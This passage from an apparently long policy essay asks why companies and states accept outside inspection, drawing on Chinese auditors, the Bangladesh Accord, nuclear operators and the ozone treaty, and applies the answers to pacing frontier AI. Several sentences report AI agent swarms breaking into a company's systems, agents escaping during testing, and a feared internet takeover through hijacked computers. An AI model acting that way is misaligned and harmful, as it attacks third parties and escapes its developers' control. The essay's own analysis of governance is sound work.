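Both firms would vote for that penalty even though it applies to them, because it raises each one's payoff from 2 to 6 and neither expects to pay it. Each firm's motive here is purely to bind its rival. Whether this works depends heavily on the size of the prize. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which a larger advantage for the winner shrinks the range of cases where any agreement makes sense. It also depends on what inspectors can observe. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need to be inside the company, or have access to its records, before their reports could reassure a rival.

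### Amodei's essay and the employees' letter

Anthropic's chief executive made both arguments in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that two developments changed his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

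Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to halt training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

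The evaluators mainly serve the need to be believed, and Amodei calls them the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. The other two steps are about binding rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would work best because it covers those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. Rivals' responses divided along the same line. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to adopt evaluators too, whereas Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right".

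A host government needs to convince investors, and an autocrat needs to convince rebels to lay down their arms, but it is less obvious whom an AI company needs to convince. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. This gives companies a commercial reason to want to be believed, but evaluators they invite voluntarily may satisfy most recruits and customers. A company needs binding inspection only if its audience suspects that it would dismiss those evaluators once their findings started to cost it money.

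The November essay goes further than the September one by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on speed. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises one principle as letting the government block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial release, when the risk is unacceptable. Support for such a power counts against the low-cost view only if Amodei expects regulators to use it on Anthropic, which is unclear.

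The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out in July, about six weeks before Amodei's first essay, and is almost entirely about binding rivals. Its 1,224 signers, who worked at the leading AI companies, wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention inspectors or penalties.

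Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count in which the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of the staff of Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Senior researchers signed at higher rates. Signing is a low rung on the ladder of acceptance because it is only public support for building tools that someone might use later. Some signers wanted more. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, called for stronger domestic transparency and for international coordination that each side could verify.

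Companies have slowed down alone, at least briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, and Amodei wrote in a post quoted by Hot Air that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company may also have selfish reasons for a short pause, since it does not want its agents breaking into other people's computers. So the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong for a pause of weeks, though it is more plausible for a delay of many months.

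Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the cooperation is clearly beneficial. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a pacing agreement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. AI companies therefore need a government's help to restrain each other by contract, even if they trust one another completely. This gives them a reason to ask for public rules, which states lack because they can restrain each other by treaty. It isn't necessarily a reason to ask for inspectors, though, because an exemption from antitrust law might be enough.

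### Whether the leaders want rules that hurt challengers

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would hold back their competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a constraint and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. It also cites economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the smugglers who profited from a ban on alcohol sales and the preachers who wanted the ban. In this case, the newspaper says, the two are the same person. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) grants that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

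The critics have a point, because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion and 20 percent for one with $100 million. A revenue threshold like the one in Anthropic's June framework can exempt the small company. But a challenger just above that threshold, with $500 million a year, would still pay 4 percent of its revenue, a hundred times the leader's share.

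The objection applies less to the evaluators than to the limits on speed. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that Anthropic's unilateral step is credible because the company spends money on it and gives up confidentiality and some freedom to manage. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have waited until the law covered them. The limits on speed, by contrast, are demands on others as well as promises by Anthropic.

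Whether those limits would favour the leader depends on how legislators write them. A cap on the capability of models that have not passed certain tests would constrain the leading company first and let the others catch up. A limit on how fast any company may improve its models would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but this is unlikely to reassure the companies trying to overtake the leader.

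A selfish motive would not make the leaders' acceptance false. If Anthropic accepted inspectors because it wanted them inside Meta, they would still inspect Anthropic. But the motive would make the acceptance selective, much as Hovi and Skodvin found with the United States and its treaties, so a better test is whether a company also supports rules that fall heavily on itself. Amodei passes one such test, at least in what he says. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. Large incumbents would normally welcome that protection, since they have the most customers who might sue.

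## The view that outside pressure produces acceptance

Some parties accept inspection that is expensive and does little to build trust in them, because refusing would leave them worse off. The tanker owners gave up cargo space to avoid having their ships detained, and some countries joined the ozone treaty to keep their Western markets. A company may also accept inspection because it fears lawsuits, a harsher law later, or an accident at a competitor that turns the public against the whole industry.

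The threatened loss has to be likely as well as large. Suppose inspection would cost a company $10 million and losing its main market would cost it $100 million. If the company sees only a 5 percent chance that the government will shut it out, refusing costs it $5 million on average, so it refuses. If the chance rises to 20 percent, refusing costs $20 million on average and the company lets the inspectors in, although it dislikes inspection as much as before.

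Like the low-cost view, this one can become circular, since anyone can say after a company accepts that refusing must have been the worse option. It is easier to test when the pressure changes but the demand stays the same, or when one shock hits many companies and they respond differently. American demands to inspect Chinese auditors had stayed much the same since 2007 when Congress backed them with a penalty in 2020. The collapse of a Bangladeshi factory building in 2013 put dozens of clothing companies under pressure at once, and they made different choices.

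### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. By 2022 the board had inspected firms in about 50 other countries, but never in mainland China. Posner's *Time Running Out Under the HFCAA* summarises a speech by YJ Fischer, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. Fischer said that the board had sought access since 2007. It had inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong but lost access to all of them after 2010. A trial inspection of one Chinese firm in 2016 failed because the authorities withheld or blacked out information that the inspectors needed.

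The Chinese side argued that audit papers might contain national security material. Fischer answered that this had not been a problem in other countries and that such material should not be in an auditor's files. But for most of this period China faced very few consequences for refusing, because the companies' shares kept trading in New York whether or not inspectors saw the audits. By the end of 2021, 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong were auditing 192 public companies together worth about $1.7 trillion.

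The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act (HFCAA) changed this in December 2020. It required the SEC to ban American trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspection of the company's audit firm for three years in a row. The count started with 2021, when the PCAOB formally found that China and Hong Kong were blocking inspections. The SEC then began to name the companies at risk. It had conclusively identified 40 by May 2022, and the list had more than tripled by the time Posner wrote. The ban could begin in 2024, or in 2023 if Congress shortened the period to two years. Fischer calculated that even if the American and Chinese governments reached an agreement, inspectors would have to finish their work by early November 2022.

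The Chinese government signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed. The agreement met three demands that the PCAOB (2022) had set out: inspectors would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers, and interview any staff involved. According to the SEC, inspectors could also keep restricted data they needed to support their findings and pass it to the SEC for use in enforcement.

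More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned companies, a type China had previously kept from them. On 15 December the board announced that it had gained complete access and withdrew its finding from the previous year.

The timing suggests that the law led China to cooperate. The 2016 trial took place without such a threat and failed. Chinese officials began helping with document requests in April 2022, four months before they signed an agreement. China's securities regulator said instead that its attitude had always been positive and constructive. The PCAOB credits the law, though it had an interest in praising an act that gave it leverage.

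Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Reuters noted that they did not mention the audit dispute, and the South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE* reported that they cited low trading volumes and high costs. But Fischer had suggested in May that China could withdraw companies that were "too sensitive to comply" so that the rest could stay. If China took that advice, it made inspection easier to accept by reducing what inspectors could see. Some sensitive cases remained, since the inspectors still examined audits of state-owned companies.

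In May 2023 the PCAOB (2023) published its first reports on the two firms. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. A deficiency was serious if the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. It had picked the eight audits partly because they looked risky, so the rates are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general. But they suggest that the inspectors had real access, because a staged inspection would probably have found fewer deficiencies.

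The PCAOB then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. It has since inspected every firm in mainland China and Hong Kong that audits US-listed companies, according to a PCAOB statement on the 2026 budget.

The auditors had already registered with the PCAOB, but the Chinese government kept the inspectors out. Congress could not fine that government, so it threatened companies whose access to American investors the government valued. A treaty on AI might need the same indirect approach, penalizing companies when their government refuses inspectors.

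### Two safety schemes after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Five months earlier a fire at another Bangladeshi factory had killed 112. Western clothing companies already knew of the danger. Gap had come close to signing a binding safety agreement in 2012 but started its own voluntary programme that October instead, according to Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013).

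Three weeks after the collapse, companies and trade unions signed the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) explains how it worked. A committee of companies and unions, chaired by the International Labour Organization, chose a safety inspector, who arranged factory inspections, and the committee published the results. Each company had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs and had to pay them enough to afford the work. The committee heard complaints that a company had broken these promises, and either side could appeal to arbitrators. Courts in the company's home country could then enforce the award. The companies therefore accepted penalties for themselves, but most of the inspection took place in their suppliers' factories.

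The Accord soon had 72 member companies from more than 15 countries, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and the Gap/Walmart scheme*, and over 200 eventually joined. In July, 17 North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. LSE Blogs describe both schemes as having independent inspections and robust enforcement of repair plans. They differed mainly in who could hold the companies to their promises. *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart Gap Plan a Sham*, from the Worker Rights Consortium, which favoured the Accord, complained that workers under the Alliance could only appeal to the companies, through a hotline or otherwise, and that the companies kept all the power to decide. It also argued that the companies could leave at "a token cost".

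The disaster can explain why so many companies acted in 2013, but not why they chose different schemes. The holdouts cited legal risk. Gap said it was "six sentences away" from signing the Accord and would join if the others accepted wording that reduced its liability. FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord* quotes a representative of one non-American brand, who said the binding terms were not a big issue for her company, though she knew they were for American ones. The legal-risk explanation is plausible because American companies are more exposed to class actions and jury trials, so the same clause could cost them more.

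But liability is not the whole explanation, because Abercrombie & Fitch and the shirt maker PVH signed the Accord even though they faced the same American courts. Walmart's spokesperson also raised a more basic objection, that the Accord imposed governance and dispute procedures on matters "appropriately left to retailers, suppliers and government", as recorded in Work in Progress' *More ‘business as usual’ in Bangladesh?* (2013). The head of the main American retail association complained that special interests, meaning the unions, were behind the plan. Companies used to bargaining with unions may have found shared control easier to accept.

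The Alliance also gave reluctant companies an alternative to the Accord. A retailer that refused the Accord and did nothing would have been easy to criticise, but one that joined the Alliance could say that it too was inspecting factories. Public anger can push companies to act, but it rarely forces them to choose the strictest scheme available.

The Accord's arbitration clause led two brands to settle claims against them. Two global union federations brought the cases in 2016, and the arbitrators never publicly named the brands. The unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed on prices that would pay for the work. In September 2017 the arbitrators decided that they could hear the claims. One brand settled that December and the other in January, before a hearing planned for March 2018, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal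 Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL, one of the two federations. The repair money came to less than $14,000 a factory, so the penalty was small for a global brand. Both brands met the terms of their settlements, and the arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018.

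The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord. The cases therefore show that brands would take part in a binding process and pay to end it, but not that they would obey a ruling against them. The money went into factory repairs, which fits Guzman's argument that parties accept enforcement more readily when violators pay compensation.

### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

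On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then each American utility had mostly run its nuclear plants in its own way, under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. The utilities learned little from each other. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced the same fault 18 months later.

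A presidential commission criticised both the nuclear industry and its regulator in October 1979, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the business for all of them. Well-run utilities therefore had a strong interest in what happened at badly run plants elsewhere.

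INPO sends a team to each plant that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The inspectors watch the work, give the managers a private report and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Rees describes annual meetings where the chief executives saw each other's grades, which embarrassed those with the worst ones. The utilities' shared insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when it set premiums. Every utility that operated a nuclear plant joined. A utility could legally resign, but it would have had trouble insuring its plants and would have alarmed the regulator.

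Although INPO was a private arrangement, its influence depended partly on the government regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the embarrassment had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the top executives soon left.

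Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement in the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the effect of peer inspection is hard to separate. This matters less for the question of acceptance, because the utilities admitted and paid for the inspectors under the threat of another accident and stricter regulation.

### Four conditions for effective pressure

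The three cases suggest that outside pressure is likely to produce acceptance when there is a credible threat, a deadline, few places to go and a shared reputation.

| Condition | Chinese auditors | Clothing companies | Nuclear operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credible threat | A trading ban already in law | Bad publicity and lost customers | Shutdown, lost insurance, stricter rules |
| Deadline | Three years of blocked inspections, later two | No legal date, but intense attention for some weeks | No fixed date |
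| Few places to go | Other stock exchanges, at a cost | A weaker rival scheme | None, since a plant cannot move |
| Shared reputation | Weak, but the law tied the companies' fates together | Strong among brands buying from Bangladesh | Very strong |

A credible threat is the only condition that clearly held in all three cases. The cases differ most clearly in whether companies opted out. Every nuclear operator joined, but five Chinese companies gave up their New York listings and 17 retailers started their own scheme. The law on Chinese auditors also shows that a legislature can tie companies' fates together even when their shared reputation is weak. A refusal by the Chinese government put every company with a blocked auditor at risk, including those willing to open their books.

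Three cases can't show how often pressure works, especially because people remember the successes. Plenty of industrial accidents have presumably led to no new inspection. The example of the 17 retailers is useful here because strong pressure produced only part of what campaigners wanted.

### What happens when the pressure lifts

One objection is that a party that accepts inspection under threat will stop cooperating once the threat recedes. The Chinese case cannot test this because the threat has never receded. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, and the PCAOB can issue a new finding against China whenever it loses access.

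Doubts about China's cooperation have continued even under that threat. Senator Rick Scott's office released a letter arguing that the agreement lets the Chinese authorities control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal. These are suspicions rather than findings, and the PCAOB says that access has worked. But a government that agreed to inspections only to avoid a penalty has a reason to cooperate as little as it can.

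The objection fits the Accord less well. News coverage of Rana Plaza had faded by the time the agreement expired in 2018, so the companies could have let it lapse quietly, but about 190 of them signed a successor. Further agreements followed in 2021 and 2023, and the International Accord describes the current programme for Bangladesh as legally binding. Staying may have been easier than joining, because inspectors had already found many of the worst faults and a company that left alone would have drawn attention to itself. However, some original members did not sign again, and those that did may have been the ones that minded inspection least.

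Acceptance that depends only on news coverage of a disaster is likely to fade as the coverage does. The pressure seems to last longer when someone turns it into a standing obligation while people are still angry. The unions did this with a contract, and the nuclear industry did it with a condition of insurance. Congress did something similar with a trading ban that takes effect after a set number of years unless inspectors get access.

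### Pressure on AI developers in late 2026

The threat is most credible in Europe. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. State fines in California and New York are much smaller. But by late 2026 the Commission had not yet used these powers against a developer, so companies could still doubt that it would block a popular product.

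In the United States, the threat of federal regulation is weak because the president has ruled out compulsory licensing and the audit bill was still unfinished after the November elections. Developers may fear that a later Congress will pass something harsher, but the nuclear utilities feared a regulator that could already close their plants.

No law gives AI developers a deadline like the one China faced. Fischer could tell the Chinese authorities roughly when inspectors had to finish. AI developers know of no date after which an uninspected model automatically loses the American or European market, although the Illinois audit rule has a start date. The European Commission decides case by case whether to restrict a model, so a developer can keep negotiating.

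Developers have few ways to avoid Europe's rules, because those rules apply to the product wherever its developer is based. They have more choice in the United States, where the September accord offers voluntary auditing. The accord could do for them what the Alliance did for Walmart and Gap, by letting them say that they already submit to outside scrutiny when lawmakers propose something stricter. Gap wanted to change only six sentences, so if the comparison holds, developers will object less to the audits in a binding law than to clauses that let outsiders sue or penalise them.

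AI developers share a reputation to some extent. The break-ins by AI agents involved both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a worse incident at either could bring new rules for all developers. But the comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks, because American utilities in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies. They could pass the cost of safety on to customers with state officials' approval, and could lend each other inspectors without helping a competitor. An AI company may win customers when a rival has an accident, and would be unlikely to want that rival's engineers inspecting its own models. A shared insurer would put pressure on developers only if they needed its cover to operate or raise money.

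On this evidence, developers are more likely to admit inspectors in Europe than to accept binding inspection in the United States, where most can still choose a milder option. An American law modelled on the Chinese case would need to set a date after which no company could sell a frontier model that inspectors had been unable to examine. It would also have to deny companies credit for joining a voluntary scheme instead.

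## The view that the terms of the regime decide

A party that refuses one set of rules may accept another that demands the same conduct. Gap, for example, objected to the legal liability in the Bangladesh Accord rather than to repairing factories.

On this view, acceptance depends on how long a party has to comply, who pays, what happens after a first breach and whether the party can leave. Unlike the low-cost view, it allows the rules themselves to be demanding. Its supporters expect a strict rule with generous terms to attract parties that would reject the same rule with harsh terms.

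### Why states break treaties they meant to keep

The managerial school offers the best-known version of this argument. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states mostly keep their treaties, though they say nobody can prove it. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes find the assumption plausible because officials save effort by following existing rules, governments spend years fitting treaties to their interests, and most people in government feel some duty to obey the law.

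Chayes and Chayes illustrate the school's three explanations for breaches, one of which is ambiguity. The GATT trade agreement banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and it was unclear whether this broke the agreement. More detailed wording doesn't always help, because it creates loopholes.

Another explanation is incapacity. A government that promises to cut air pollution has to change the behavior of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, experts and money. Even rich governments fail at this kind of control. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used American and West German suppliers, although both countries controlled such exports. The last explanation is time. An economy may need years to adjust, and a country can look like a violator before it has finished.

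Besides clearer rules and practical help, Chayes and Chayes recommend what they call jawboning. The other members of a treaty ask a suspected violator to explain itself, help it with any real difficulty, and reject its excuses one by one until it must either comply or openly defy them. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory. The United States complained for years without leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

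Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive a good deal of cheating, much as a speed limit survives drivers who go ten miles an hour over it. Negotiators can therefore start with modest duties that most countries can manage, then raise them as members gain experience. Chayes and Chayes see some shallow treaties as a first step, whereas Downs and colleagues see such treaties as evidence that states avoid enforcement.

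Their three explanations don't fit every treaty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution mainly in Europe, had clear wording and gave its members adequate time, but some members missed their targets. Those with more political capacity did no better than the rest.

### Tribunals, time limits and escape clauses

Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, agrees that terms decide whether states cooperate but disagrees with Chayes and Chayes about penalties. She argues that negotiators choose terms to fit the obstacle they face. Countries that agree on a technical standard don't need a punishment clause, because they have little reason to depart from the standard later, but they do need one if each would gain by polluting while the others cut back. She expects that without one, states will cheat and often refuse to ratify at all. In such cases a penalty can attract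 members, because each wants the others bound.

Her evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half contain a procedure for settling disputes. Less than a third of environmental agreements have one, and about twice that share of human rights agreements do. Her overall figure is higher than Guzman's partly because she also counts clauses that only encourage friendly negotiation.

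An analysis of the sample that Koremenos (2009) summarises in *The Continent of International Law* found that dispute procedures are more common where states face serious uncertainty, are strongly tempted to cheat, or make promises a government may later regret. If negotiators simply disliked tribunals, they would presumably leave them out of these agreements.

In the sample, 96 percent of agreements include some form of flexibility. A time limit ends the agreement on a set date unless the members extend it. An escape clause lets a state suspend a duty in an emergency, and a reservation lets it exclude a duty when it joins. These terms often come with conditions, such as proof of the emergency or advance notice of withdrawal, which make them harder to abuse.

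Uncertainty helps to explain why flexibility is so common. A government may be willing to comply with an agreement and still fear that it will turn out badly. Koremenos and her assistants examined an earlier set of 145 agreements and judged that 66 percent dealt with uncertainty about future circumstances, but only 27 percent with a strong temptation to cheat.

The negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a time limit can win acceptance. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty, but the countries giving up nuclear weapons didn't want to bind themselves forever to a bargain whose effects they couldn't foresee. They compromised on a 25-year term, after which the members would decide how to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

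The sample includes only agreements that came into force, so it can't show how many failed negotiations would have succeeded with better terms. The coders also had to infer each agreement's underlying problem from its aims and history. Koremenos had different people record the terms, which reduces the risk that coders found a pattern because they expected it. Her results are good evidence that negotiators choose terms carefully, but weaker evidence that particular terms get reluctant states to join.

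### Help and trade limits in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol combines most of these terms. It grew out of a 1985 convention that required governments only to cooperate on research and policy. The 1987 protocol required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 2000. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using CFCs completely by 2000.

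The Montreal Protocol became much more demanding over time and still gained members, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, though Downs and colleagues may be right that it was shallow at first. Cheaper substitutes for CFCs also helped, so good terms were not the only cause.

Members have to report their use of the chemicals every year. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported in full. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the skills to collect the figures. The members responded mainly with technical help, and reporting improved.

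The members adopted a procedure for suspected breaches in 1992, after an earlier trial version. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure*, a government that doubts another's compliance sends evidence to the treaty's secretariat, which has two weeks to forward the complaint to the other government. A country can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts. A committee of member states looks for a solution, and the full membership decides what to do. The Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* starts with help, then moves to cautions, and ends with the suspension of treaty rights, including those related to trade and funding.

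The treaty also has a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. According to Chayes and Chayes, it was the first treaty to include a promise of significant money for this purpose. Countries outside the treaty get no money from the fund, and members may not trade the controlled chemicals with them.

The effects of the money and the trade limits are hard to separate because both applied to many of the same countries at the same time. The trade limits probably mattered most to countries that depended on foreign markets or suppliers. China and India had large domestic markets and stayed out at first, although the 1987 text already provided for trade restrictions on non-members. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members agreed to create the fund, which suggests that the prospect of restrictions alone was not enough. But the restrictions were also starting to take effect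 in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that the money made the difference.

The effects of technical help and the trade limits are easier to tell apart once a country has joined, because the ban on trade with non-members no longer threatens it. Better reporting by poor countries is therefore due more to technical help than to the trade limits.

### Russia's missed deadline

Russia was a harder case than a country that was unable to complete the required paperwork. It had inherited the Soviet Union's chemical plants and obligations, and as a developed country it had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996. In 1995 Russia and several other former Soviet bloc countries told the members that they would have trouble meeting the deadline.

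The committee treated this as a self-report. Its members asked Russia for data and a detailed plan, and supported international funding on condition that Russia made progress. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals largely to other former Soviet states, over its objections.

According to the World Bank, Russia's annual use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 in 1998, and its production fell from 118,000 tonnes to about 12,000. Much of this decline probably had little to do with the treaty, since Soviet industry was collapsing and the decline began before the aid arrived. Aid mattered more for the last part of the decline. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid for the remaining industrial users to switch chemicals, and a related project committed Russia to closing all its production plants in 2000. The World Bank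 expected Russia to comply that year, about four years late.

The members also responded mildly to a later, smaller breach. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of a related group of chemicals to a country that had not accepted two of the treaty's amendments. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* records that this broke the trade rules but no further action was necessary, because Russia had since tightened its controls.

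*The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) concluded that the procedure had already made the treaty significantly more effective. Researchers who favour enforcement reply that such soft procedures work only when the duties require little or when the procedures are backed by a threat.

The ozone treaty gives this view considerable support. Annual reporting required little of members, so help was enough to secure it. Closing Russia's factories required much more, and there the members used conditions on funding and limits on exports. Donors could withhold the money they had promised, so the aid also served as a threat.

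But the members got results without fining or expelling Russia. Expulsion might have left it free to keep making the chemicals, while the funding gave it a reason to stay and supply data. The Russian case is therefore better evidence for combining mild penalties with help than for help alone or harsh punishment.

Chayes and Chayes' own examples also involve pressure. The United States linked the Krasnoyarsk radar to progress on future arms agreements. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and Japan risked losing the chance to host the wildlife treaty's next meeting. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in extreme cases, so their disagreement with the enforcement school is partly about how often such cases arise. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai adds that Downs and colleagues showed that governments kept some American–Soviet arms treaties partly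 because they expected punishment for any dramatic breach, even though the texts provided for none.

### What carries over to AI developers

Ambiguous terms are likely to cause trouble for AI developers too. Lawyers already disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers agents that escape during testing. Under the Illinois law, auditors will have to decide whether a developer "substantially complied", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer and an auditor could disagree about that in good faith.

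Frontier AI developers can already afford engineers and auditors, so a fund like the ozone treaty's would mostly pay for things they could buy themselves. They could still be unable to comply, because some audit methods haven't been invented yet. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. If a law required those two levels now, even willing developers would fail, and joint research would help more than fines.

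Companies can't opt out of a binding law, but generous terms can affect how hard they fight it beforehand and how much they tell inspectors afterwards. Five kinds of terms seem most relevant: time to correct faults, lower penalties for faults the company reports itself, expiry dates, a chance to challenge findings before publication, and recognised standards.

### Time to correct a fault

A correction period gives a developer a set time to fix a fault before it faces a penalty. Illinois has something similar for companies that first come under its law after the audit rule starts in 2028, which have 90 days before the rule applies to them. The law also fines developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file or correct a disclosure statement, so a developer that corrects one quickly pays little.

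Correction periods work well for missing documents or weak internal controls, but badly for irreversible harm. Russia's extra years of production damaged the ozone layer gradually, so the other members had time to respond. But if thieves copy a dangerous model because its developer protected it poorly, fixing the security a month later won't undo the theft.

### Lower penalties for self-reported faults

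A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for developers who report their own faults would address the problem Virkkunen described, that European officials learned of some AI incidents from the press.

Suppose a developer finds a fault that carries a $1 million fine and thinks regulators have a 20 percent chance of discovering it themselves. Hiding the fault costs $200,000 on average and reporting it costs $1 million, so the developer hides it. If the fine for a reported fault falls to $100,000, reporting costs less than hiding. But the lower fine also halves the expected cost of having a fault, which weakens the developer's reason to prevent one.

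Regulators can avoid this by raising the fine for concealment at the same time.

| Fine if hidden and discovered | Fine if reported | Average cost of hiding | What the developer does | Average cost of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 | Hides it | $200,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | Reports it | $100,000 |
| $2 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | Reports it | $300,000 |

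The last arrangement reveals the fault and gives the developer more reason to prevent the next one. It works only if regulators can find some hidden faults through inspection and penalize them. Bad publicity could also deter reporting. If reporting cost the developer $5 million in lost business, none of these discounts would be enough, though a confidential report might avoid part of that loss.

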